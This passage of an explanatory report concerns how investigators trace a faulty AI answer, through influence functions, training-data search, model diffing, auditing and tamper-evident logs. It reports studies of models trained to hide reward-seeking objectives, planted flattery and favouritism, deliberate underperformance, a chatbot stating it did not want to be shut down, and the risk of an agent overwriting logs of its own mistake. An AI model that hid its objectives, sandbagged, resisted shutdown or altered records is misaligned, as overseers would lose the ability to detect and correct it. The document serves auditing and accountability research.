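The testers' reply is the right kind of evidence, but its strength depends on how many answers they compared. If the website cut Claude's error rate in half, from 33 to 17 per cent, comparing about 100 answers from each version would probably reveal the difference. Detecting a fall from 33 to 30 per cent would take nearly 3,800 from each. "Comparable" results could therefore rule out a large benefit from the missing safeguards but not a small one. Wang and colleagues' results give the testers a little support, since websites usually did slightly worse than APIs. But Wang and colleagues switched off web search for Claude, so they couldn't measure its effect, and it may be the most important safeguard here.

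In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and others tested five models at Columbia University. Meta dismissed the results as "meaningless" because the test didn't mirror normal use of a chatbot (Fortune, 2024). The organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the websites, but defended testing them because other services are built on them. That defence is fair for claims about those services, but the test doesn't show what a voter would see on a company's own website.

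A better test of Claude would send the same voting questions to the same model on the same day through the website and the API, with search on and off in each. Outsiders could attempt this, but they couldn't separate the effect of search from the effect of the instructions that come with it. Anthropic publishes one version of its website prompt, which it uses in some chats with search off, but not the versions it uses with search on. Only Anthropic could swap those prompts while leaving search on, and it would have to publish the error rates for anyone else to judge its explanation.

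## What do the weights and the training data add?

Swapping components can show that B's fine-tuning raised the rate of wrong doses, but not which of B's conversations were responsible or whether something in A's pretraining text had made the model prone to the mistake. To find out, an investigator needs the weights, the training data or both.

### Tracing an answer to training examples

The surest way to learn whether a training example affected an answer is to remove it, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. B could do this a few times with its pharmacy conversations, but A can't repeat pretraining for every document. Influence functions, a technique statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the result without retraining.

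Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, write the influence of a training example z on a measured quantity f as

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and f could be the log-probability of the wrong dose. L is the loss, or the model's error in predicting z. ∇f and ∇L list how much f and L would change with a small change to each weight. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total training error curves as the weights move. Giving z a little more emphasis in training would push the weights in some direction. H⁻¹ shrinks that push wherever the rest of the data tightly constrains the weights, and ∇f converts what remains into a change in f. Dividing the influence by the number of training examples gives the estimated effect of adding one more copy of z, and reversing the sign gives the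 estimated effect of removing it.

Suppose a toy model has a single weight, the average of the ten doses in its training data, and its loss is half the squared error. The average is 50 mg, and one dose is 100 mg. The influence of that dose on the prediction is 100 − 50 = 50, so the estimated effect of removing it is to lower the prediction by 50/10 = 5 mg. The other nine doses average 44.4 mg, so removing it actually lowers the prediction by 5.6 mg.

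For a language model the estimate is much rougher. For a model with 52 billion weights, H would be a table with 52 billion rows and 52 billion columns. Grosse and colleagues studied models of up to that size by using an approximation that treats each layer separately and builds its table from two much smaller ones. In one test they looked for the training passages that most influenced a chatbot's statement that it didn't want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top passages only shared words with the statement, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top passage was a scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with a human crew to stay. Influence was also spread over many passages, so if the wrong dose arose in the same way, no single document would be responsible for it.

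Grosse and colleagues listed several limits. They studied pretrained models without fine-tuning and searched only part of the training text. Their formula also assumes that training has settled at a single best set of weights, which is seldom true of a neural network. Earlier researchers had found that the formula's estimates poorly matched the results of actual retraining. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (2025) extends the method to models trained in several stages, like the clinic's. Applying it to the clinic's model would require someone to have both A's training text and B's weights.

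Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence functions against real retraining. They trained small models on a full set of text and again without the sentences that supported certain facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. When only the first model knew a fact, it had presumably learned the fact from the removed sentences, so influence functions should rank them highly. At best, 35 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, and for models trained on Wikipedia the best figure was 26 per cent. Most of the other sentences named only one half, for example Paris without France. These may have helped the model a little, but they would be weak evidence against whoever supplied them. The method did better on some grammatical patterns, reaching 86 per cent for one.

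Removing the supporting sentences also had surprisingly little effect. The Wikipedia model had learned 20.5 per cent of the facts that its text covered well, and removing those sentences lowered this by only 3.2 percentage points. An outdated dosing table in A's data might therefore fail the but-for test, because the model could have learned the same dose from scattered hints elsewhere.

Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken attributions could lead to "unwarranted blame". Their models were far smaller than commercial ones, so the percentages may not apply to commercial models. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites similar findings for large language models, where influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting the data.

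A would need far more computing time than B to score its training data. In *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), scoring 1,000 fine-tuning examples took 1,161 seconds, not counting the preparation of H. At that speed, B could score 50,000 conversations in about 16 hours. Three billion pretraining documents would take over a century on the same hardware, so A would need far more computers or have to search a sample and risk missing the table.

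### Searching for the same words

Searching the training text for the words of the answer is much quicker. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. The tool searches all 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

The tool is fast because its index sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow it, so a program can look up a phrase as if in a dictionary. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data and keeps the long and unusual ones. It then lists up to ten documents for each, starting with those closest in topic to the conversation.

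A match shows that the words were in the training data, not that they caused the answer. Liu and colleagues say that users shouldn't interpret the documents as causes. The phrase "500 mg every six hours" might appear on thousands of pages, and the model might have produced it without any one of them. The search can also miss a real source, because a model that learned a dose from a table may state it in a sentence that nobody has written before. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) demonstrates a similar weakness in computer code. Renaming the variables broke up the matches, and for longer passages OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first.

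The search is still a good way to find possible causes. If A found an outdated dosing table copied across hundreds of websites, it could then test the table's effect with influence functions or by training a small model without it.

### Screening data before training

B could also look for trouble before it fine-tunes anything. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can extract one from nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language. Each training example then gets a score:

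score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

In this formula, x is the question, y is the answer in the training data, and y′ is the answer the model would have given before fine-tuning. The function a gives the model's internal activity for a question and answer, and v is the persona vector. A high score means the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer, so training on it will probably strengthen the trait.

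Kowal and colleagues tested the score on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful or faulty and half were ordinary. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and measured how malicious its answers were. The score worked well for bad medical advice and offensive opinions. It became unreliable for maths answers with mistakes, where influence functions did better but took about eight times as long. An even simpler score, which leaves out the model's own answer, sometimes failed completely on the maths data.

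But that simpler score did best on real conversations written by volunteers. A model trained on the safest 5 per cent of them followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them, and scored about 0.8 out of 100 for malice instead of 2.3.

This kind of screening may not require access to the weights. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment with a dataset that mixed secure and insecure code. Removing the half closest to "toxic" features inside the model cut the number of misaligned outputs from 87 to 57, but using a language model to judge which data to remove worked about as well. Persona vectors would be more valuable for data that looks innocent to a reader, such as the number lists that give a model trained on them a love of owls, but Kowal and colleagues didn't test that.

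The larger problem for the clinic is that a wrong dose isn't a personality trait. A vector for carelessness might flag some of B's worst conversations, but it would probably pass accurate conversations about adults and so miss a shortage of conversations about children. That shortage is one of the likelier explanations for the patient's dose.

### Comparing the model before and after

When the training data is missing, the weights may still contain clues to it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 pieces of unrelated text through models from before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted the original model's internal activity from the fine-tuned model's over the first five tokens of each text, averaged the result, and translated it into the words it most resembled. They also added the difference back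 into the fine-tuned model to exaggerate what it had learned. A model trained on false facts about baking then began to write recipe manuals when they asked it for a joke.

An AI agent used these results to try to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With five questions to the models, it identified the general subject for 91 per cent of them. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. One model had learned to love cats from lists of numbers, and the comparison immediately brought up the words "cat" and "kitty". B could therefore use this method to look for hidden traits in conversations it bought from a data company.

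The method works because narrow training leaves a constant bias in the model, even on unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the training data, the agent's average grade fell below the level needed to identify the subject. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left few or no traces. B's pharmacy data is probably narrow enough to leave some, but knowing that the model learned about medicines doesn't help someone looking for a mistake about children's doses. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which turns activation differences into sentences, leaves fine-tuning with broad or unknown aims to future work.

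Investigators can also compare the weights themselves. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted hidden behaviours in a small Qwen model. Their best method put a word describing the behaviour among its first ten results in 11 of 12 settings, though no single method worked against every attempt to hide a behaviour. They knew which word to look for, but a real investigator would have to recognise it in a list.

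A difference between two models is easy to over-interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that finding a feature only in the fine-tuned model doesn't show that the model uses it. Some of the difference is also due to chance. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different random seeds and mapped which internal features were active together. On their scale, the fine-tuned models were about 0.06 from the original and about 0.036 from each other. So more than half of the apparent effect of B's data could be variation that a rerun would also produce.

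They recommend comparing any difference with several reruns, but this can take many reruns. Under their assumptions, k reruns cannot bring the probability of a false alarm below 1/(k + 1). With four reruns, the minimum is one in five, and reaching the conventional one in twenty would take 19. Only B has the data and settings to do these reruns.

A firm without the weights can compare two models' answers instead. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that using a language model to describe how two models' behaviour differs worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. D could compare two versions of an assistant this way if its host still offered both.

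### Finding a fault that nobody has described

An investigator may not know what kind of fault to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find one anyway. They trained a model to pursue high scores from the automated graders used in AI training, even where the graders were wrong. For example, it would add chocolate to recipes because documents in its training data said that graders rewarded this. The researchers also trained it not to reveal the objective. Four teams then looked for anything worrying without knowing the objective.

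Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they searched the data, examined the model's internal features with sparse autoencoders and tried to provoke revealing answers. The fourth team could only send the model questions through an API, and did not find the objective.

This result suggests that inside access helps, but four teams are too few to show how much. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the API. That team lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from the result which mattered more. The data also contained documents that almost explicitly described the planted behaviour. B's conversations would not explain an accidental fault in this way.

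Later researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the exercise hundreds of times. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in a Llama model, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. Combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model to conceal it produced 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

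| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes the start of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a tool that steers the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tools didn't look inside the model. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When it was made to write a user's message, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent investigating it then discovered the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models. On models with stronger training in concealment,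 the same tools lowered the rate by almost 4 percentage points. The agents often followed false leads or failed to see what a clue meant.

These results seem to contradict those of Marks and colleagues, but the agents in AuditBench had neither the training data nor the original model for comparison. Minder and colleagues' agent, which could compare the two models, did far better than one that could only chat. The studies used different models and behaviours, so this evidence is only suggestive, but a model's weights may be much less useful to an investigator without something to compare them with. The three best tools also require control over the raw text the model receives, which a provider's API may not allow.

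Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an earlier auditing game in which outside access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

### A habit that OpenAI traced to a reward

Researchers studying a planted behaviour can check their explanation against its known cause, but developers investigating a real fault don't know the cause in advance. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one investigation of a real fault. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the company found that the word "goblin" had become 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers. The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4 used such words even more.

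OpenAI then noticed that mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which used a system prompt asking for playful language. That setting accounted for 2.5 per cent of answers but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, roughly 78 times the rate per answer elsewhere.

As with the wolf-loving Qwen model, changing the prompt would have removed most of the behaviour without revealing where it came from. OpenAI could also look at the training records. It compared answers to the same tasks and found that, in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. The model's own answers then went into later training data, which probably reinforced the behaviour.

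OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company had to add an instruction against goblins to the prompt for its coding tool, Codex.

The explanation is convincing because several kinds of records support it, although OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model with only the reward removed. The published evidence came from usage data, reward scores and saved training outputs, not from reading the model's weights. An outside firm normally wouldn't have those records. A business that built its product on GPT-5.4 could have removed the playful wording from its own prompt and still seen goblins in the model's output.

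### Who could run these methods for the clinic

The clinic's model has open base weights and private fine-tuned weights, which B and C hold.

| Method | A, base developer | B, fine-tuner | C, host | D, deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of pretraining text | Yes for its own model; needs B's weights for the tuned one | Needs A's text | Needs A's text | No |
| Influence of fine-tuning examples | Needs B's data and weights | Yes | Needs B's data | No |
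| Word search in pretraining text | Yes | Only if A publishes the text | Only if A publishes the text | Only if A publishes the text |
| Screening with persona vectors | Needs B's data | Yes | Needs B's data | Needs B's data |
| Comparing internal activity before and after | Needs B's weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comparing answers | If C or D gives it access | Yes | Yes | Yes, if C offers both versions |
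| Checking rewards and training records | Its own training only | Its own training only | No | No |

B can do the most, and it is also one of the firms most likely to be at fault. If B had used the developer's own fine-tuning service, the developer could in principle run every method here, while B could do little more than reread its examples and compare answers.

Supervised access would let an investigator, rather than the suspects, run the tests. The investigator could run agreed searches and comparisons on A's and B's computers and take away the results without copying the weights or the patients' conversations. That would answer much of the objection about trade secrets and privacy. For example, A could let the investigator search its pretraining text for the dose and see the matching passages without handing over the rest.

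The investigator would still depend on the firms to supply the right model and the complete data. The arrangement would be of little use if the firms' staff also chose the questions or could withhold results they disliked, so the investigator should be able to write their own tests and report the ones that found nothing. Anthropic's planned arrangement with METR is narrower, since it covers transcripts of test runs. Access to the training data would take more staff time and computing, which is hard to justify for one wrong dose but easier if many patients received similar ones.

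An investigator who can't get everything should probably ask for B's training data and both versions of the model before A's pretraining text. B's dataset is small enough to search completely, and B can afford to retrain without the suspicious examples. Searching A's text might take months and produce only a list of documents that could have contributed.

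## What would a log have to record?

A substitution test has to start from the configuration that gave the patient the wrong dose. Once D has edited its prompt or C has loaded a newer model, that configuration may exist only in a log, the record that software writes automatically as it runs.

### One answer, field by field

The table lists the entries an investigator would need to reconstruct the patient's conversation, who could write each one, and what the investigator couldn't determine without it.

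| Field | Who can write it | What nobody could settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and a request number | C and D | Which of C's records belongs to this patient |
| Exact model and adapter version | C; B can confirm which file it delivered | Whether C was running an older model than the one D tested |
| Every layer of the prompt | D for its own layer; C for the joined text | Whether D's request for short answers was active that day |
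| Conversation | C and D | Whether the patient gave an age |
| Retrieved text | D | Whether an outdated leaflet supplied the dose |
| Tool calls and results | D; the tool's owner for what happened inside it | Whether a dose calculator was wrong or the model misread it |
| Sampling settings and hosting software | C | Whether compression or a high temperature made the error likelier |
| Filter decisions | Whichever firm runs the filter | Whether a filter cut a warning out of the answer |
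| Human actions | D | Whether a pharmacist saw the answer before the patient did |
| Outcome | D, if someone reports it | How much the patient took and whether it did any harm |

LoRA fine-tuning produces an adapter, a small file of changes that the host loads on top of the base weights. C has to identify both files, because loading last month's adapter on the right base gives a different model.

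A is absent from the table because it published its weights and has no contact with the conversation. If D used A's model through an API, A would write everything C writes here.

The joined text is probably the most valuable entry that D can't write. D's copy shows what D sent, but C's software may have added instructions or dropped the oldest messages to fit a length limit. If the patient gave an age in the first message and C's software dropped that message, D's log would make it look as if the model had ignored an age that it never received.

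Human actions are easy to leave out of a log because no software produces them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight, which logs of inputs, outputs and errors don't capture. If a pharmacist at the clinic had to approve children's doses, the log needs to show whether the answer reached the pharmacist and what they did with it. News of the outcome comes last, perhaps weeks later by telephone, so D's log must accept new entries without letting anyone change earlier ones.

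Even a complete log would leave some questions open. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between records from a system, which describe what it did, and records about it, such as training data, test results and risk assessments. The log could show that D's request for short answers was active, but not whether D had ever tried that prompt on a question about a child. For that, the investigator would need D's test results.

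### Joining the records and trusting them

C may handle thousands of D's requests a day, and the two firms' clocks may disagree. So that the firms can match their records, D's software can generate a random number for each question and send it with the text. C stores the number with its entry, and so does any outside tool that the assistant calls. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording how a request moves through software, follows requests this way. The number should be new each time, because if D used the patient's file number instead, every firm in the chain could link all of that patient's questions.

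Some entries are secret. C may not want customers to read its safety instructions, but D needs some assurance that C won't rewrite them after a complaint. A hash function can provide it. The function turns a text of any length into a short string, and changing one character of the text gives a completely different string. Finding a second text with the same hash is practically impossible. Before any complaint, C gives D the value

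c = H(r ‖ s),

where H is the hash function, s is the secret instruction, r is a long random number, and ‖ means that C joins the two. If an investigator asks later, C reveals r and s, and the investigator checks that they produce c. Until then D learns nothing about the instruction. Without the random number, D could hash likely instructions, such as "Keep answers short", until one matched. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, an experiment on AI auditors, used a simple version of this technique by recording a hash of the prompts before collecting any data.

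A commitment of this kind proves only that C had the text by a certain date. C could commit to one instruction and load another. C would do better to hash the full joined text of each request and return the hash with the answer. C could still lie, but it would have to lie within seconds, before it knew anything had gone wrong.

The log as a whole needs similar protection. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the previous hash:

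hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ).

Changing the fifth entry changes the fifth hash and every later one. If C sends its latest hash to D or to an outside timestamping service every hour, it can't rewrite last week's records without being detected. C can still fail to record a request, but D would then have a request number that is missing from C's log.

The assistant should not be able to write to the log, since an agent with access to the clinic's files could overwrite the evidence of its own mistake. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, put their recording software between the agents they studied and the language model, where it copied every request and response without any change to the agents.

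The firms also have to agree on when an investigator may read the records. C could encrypt them with a key split into three shares, one each for C, D and an independent custodian, so that any two shares open a record. No firm could then browse the archive alone, and neither C nor D could block an investigation that the other two supported. They could require a written complaint and limit each release to the conversation it concerns. (C would still see the text while processing it, so this protects only the stored copy.)

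### Do fuller records improve diagnosis?

Researchers have tested this mostly on systems run by a single developer, where several AI agents work on a task together. When the task fails, a language model reads the log and names the agent and step at fault.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 such systems in a dataset called Who&When. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per failure, deciding where each failure began, and were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their judgements. They applied a but-for test, looking for the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Automated methods identified the right agent in at most 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in at most 14.2 per cent.

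Those logs contained what each agent wrote but not everything it had read. Chen and colleagues judged that this made at least 21 per cent of the failures impossible to attribute reliably. They recorded 220 new failures in full, then removed parts of the record to see how much worse the diagnoses became.

| Record available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Without the description of the system and its settings | 57% | 23% |
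| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Inputs mattered most for finding the step, and D would lack them if C refused to share the joined text. Rerunning the task from a suspected step raised accuracy in finding the step a little further, to 33 per cent. Early mistakes were hard to find in one of the three systems, where the method identified 8 per cent of the decisive steps that fell in the first third of a run and 52 per cent of those in the last third.

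The two studies define fault differently, so they could blame different parties for the same error at the clinic. Suppose the model gives a wrong dose and the pharmacist responsible for checking the dose lets it through. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the model is at fault because its mistake came first. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the pharmacist is at fault because the failure was still avoidable until the check failed. A more complete log can't show which rule is right, and a score on either benchmark partly measures agreement with the rule its designers chose.

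Newer methods do better. *FALAT* (2026) organises the log into a hierarchy and narrows the search from coarse to fine, taking into account how the candidate steps depend on one another. It found the right step in 46.0 per cent of Who&When's automatically generated systems and 29.1 per cent of its hand-built ones, where the best original method found under 9 per cent. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports 28 to 31 per cent on another dataset, against 2 to 4 per cent for a language model that simply reads the log. These methods could save an investigator time, but a firm shouldn't have to pay damages based on their results alone.

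### Which details matter

Recording more helps only if the extra material is the right kind. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) built 216 artificial failures in which an early component picked a valid reference to the wrong record. Nothing looked wrong until several steps later, when another component followed the reference and updated that record. Zhu and Pu then showed five recent models different versions of each log, along with logs of 96 runs without a fault.

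With the full log, the models found the step where the failure began in 33.8 to 97.2 per cent of cases. With only the fields that fit OpenTelemetry's general conventions, they still detected almost every failure, but none found the origin more than 0.5 per cent of the time, and they nearly always blamed the visible symptom instead. Removing only the early component's choice of reference from the full log reduced every model's score to zero. When the tools' inputs and results were removed instead, four of the five models did as well as before or better.

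The zero is partly due to the design, because Zhu and Pu built the failures in pairs that became identical without that choice, so no method could get more than half of them right. A firm can also add its own fields to an OpenTelemetry log. On the natural failures that Chen and colleagues collected, the same five models found the decisive step in only 9.6 to 24.3 per cent of cases, even with the full content (cut to fit). They found it in none after Zhu and Pu blanked out the content.

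For the clinic, the equivalent missing choice might be which leaflet D's search software selected, and from which list. A log that recorded only "search completed" would look in order but lead an investigator to blame the model.

Zhu and Pu also gave the models logs that fitted two different origins equally well and told them to decline to answer in such cases. With the more detailed of these logs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named an origin every time. Claude Opus 5 did so in 12.5 per cent of cases, and never when the instructions told it to rule out the alternatives first. Anyone using a model to read logs should first test whether it declines to answer when a log doesn't contain enough information to identify the origin.

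### Reports that already name a suspect

Instead of C's log, D may get only a report in which C describes what it found and whom it suspects. Arslan simulated this with a supply chain of six companies, each represented by an AI agent that filed a report. Arslan introduced a defect at one of the first five, and an AI auditor had to work out which.

In one set of runs, the agents used GPT-4.1 mini. When none of them had suspected the right company, the auditor identified it from their reports in 4.1 per cent of cases, far below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The auditor identified it in 60.3 per cent of the same cases when given the raw documents instead. When Arslan deleted only the line of each report that named a suspect, the auditor's accuracy from the reports rose to 45.2 per cent.

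When some agent had suspected the right company, deleting the line that recorded the suspicions lowered accuracy from 70.5 to 55.7 per cent. On these figures, hiding the suspicions improves overall accuracy if they are wrong more than about a quarter of the time. In a second simulation, of a software supply chain, hiding them did no clear harm.

The auditor hardly checked the accusations it received. It accused nobody in the 7,996 cases without a fault where every agent stayed silent. When an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent company in 34.4 or 62.6 per cent of cases, depending on which model the agents used. Stronger auditors had the same weakness to varying degrees. When the GPT-4.1 mini agents' suspicions were wrong, GPT-5 found the true origin in 5.0 per cent of cases with the line and 28.1 per cent without it. Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 13.5 per cent with the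 line and 52.5 per cent without it.

Arslan recommends keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that the auditor can work without the conclusions. The advice seems even better suited to a real chain than to the simulation, because C and D would have money at stake, unlike the simulated agents, and so each would have a reason to suspect the other.

### What European law will require

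Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as software that identifies faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database was searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

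The list does not include the prompt or the model version. *Record Keeping*, from the appliedAI Institute, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what to record for other systems, and that firms have to work it out from the system's purpose and a risk assessment. D could therefore comply with a log that leaves out some of the fields in the clinic's table.

Two other articles of the Act govern how long firms keep the logs. Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, covers the "provider", the firm that puts the system into use under its own name. *Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, covers the "deployer", an organisation that uses the system. Both must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Six months is longer than it took to discover any of the 2026 incidents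 at OpenAI and Anthropic.

But each duty covers only logs that the firm controls. D might count as both provider and deployer, while C, which only runs the model, would probably be neither. Neither article would then cover C's record of the joined text and the model version unless D's contract gave D control of it. C could delete its half of the evidence after 30 days, even if D kept its own half for six months.

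The logging duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, according to the National Law Review, but the Digital Omnibus postponed these and the other high-risk duties to December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now August 2028.

Standards bodies are using the time to write more detailed rules. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard whose first part covers logging, went to CEN and CENELEC members for comment in May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* describes an international draft with common requirements and an information model for AI logs, and gives June 2027 as the publication date of the European version. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the international draft had reached its final stage but neither standard was finished. A summary on StandICT.eu describes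 the European draft as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it may do little to bind a host like C.

### The case for recording less

A legal demand for logs can affect people outside the lawsuit. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company on May 13, 2025, to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments to people who had nothing to do with the case, but a district judge upheld the order. The order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise customers and businesses with zero-retention arrangements. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, though it still had to hold some of what it had already saved. The court later ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations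 with identifying details removed.

Someone who asked ChatGPT about an illness that summer could not erase the conversation by deleting it. A safety log creates the same risk, because a court can order its use in an unrelated dispute even if the firm collected it for accident investigations.

The order was so broad because the newspaper couldn't say in advance which conversations mattered. The patient's parent can identify the conversation by clinic and day, so C could keep full records briefly and freeze only the one a complaint concerns. Hashes would partly help if the complaint comes too late. C could delete the text after 30 days and keep only the request number, the hashes and their random numbers. D or the patient could then produce their own copy of the conversation, and an investigator could check it against C's hash. C would have to hash each part of the input separately, and any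 part that nobody else had kept would still be lost. Data-protection law may also treat a hash as personal data if firms can link it to a patient.

Staff have reasons to object too. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 47 per cent said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance. One described an "Orwellian feeling". Almost a quarter said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent had seen people change records in bulk to meet performance targets and change them back after the audit. A hash chain would expose such edits, but it wouldn't stop someone from recording a false entry.

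The same survey also partly supports record-keeping. Fifty-eight respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them called the changes positive. Some colleagues had become more careful. The respondents came from an online panel, most had five years' experience or less, and the survey covered algorithmic systems in general, so the percentages are only a rough guide to AI products. The clinic could reduce the problem by recording that a pharmacist approved a dose and barring managers from using the entry to measure how fast the pharmacist works.

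Storage is cheap for a small deployer like D. If each record took 100 kilobytes and D answered 1,000 questions a day, six months of records would fill about 18 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. A host with a billion requests a day would need a million times as much storage. The host could save space by storing each prompt or leaflet once and recording only its hash afterwards. Staff time to review and protect the records would probably cost D more than the disks.

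Security may be the hardest objection to answer. A full log puts patients' questions, D's prompt and the results of its database searches in one place, so a single theft would expose them all. Chappidi and colleagues point out that attackers can also break in through the logging software itself, as they could through a flaw discovered in 2021 in Log4j, a widely used logging tool. Splitting the encryption key reduces the damage from a stolen archive, and deleting records on schedule limits how much there is to steal. The risk of a full log is hardly justified for a chatbot that recommends films, but it probably is for one that tells a fourteen-year-old how much medicine to take, at least for the six months that the AI Act would require.

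## How can anyone show which model was running and where it came from?

C's log may give a model name for the patient's conversation, but C's own software wrote that name. To rely on it, an investigator has to find out what B built the model from, whether the file on C's machines is the one B delivered, and whether C used that file to answer the patient. These questions need different evidence, because confirming that C has an exact copy of B's file doesn't show what B built the model from.

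### What the documents contain

A model card, which a developer publishes with a model, describes the model's purpose, training data, test results and limitations. An AI bill of materials puts much of the same information into fixed fields that software can read, so D could check automatically whether anything it uses depends on a model with a known fault.

Evidence of which model was running and where it came from depends on what the publisher chose to write. On Hugging Face, which hosts nearly three million models, publishers can leave the base-model field blank, and nobody verifies what they enter (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an open-source tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was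 54 out of 100.

| Information in the bill of materials | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |

Even a score of 54 is generous, since 20 of the 100 points were for basics such as a serial number, which every file had. But the tool may have caused some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe, and Erfan and colleagues accept that its text extraction may have affected the results.

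Researchers also draw family trees that link each published model to its parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) did this for 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found that a model's card tends to be shorter than its parent's and to rely more on templates.

Many of the links are missing. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that about 60 per cent of some 800,000 models had no card or a card with no useful information about the base model. The remaining cards often named the original ancestor instead of the direct parent. After checking 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the remaining models had a card naming the parent, or at most about one in five of all the models. If B had started from another firm's medical version of A's model, B's card might mention only A, and the investigator would never look at the other firm's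 data.

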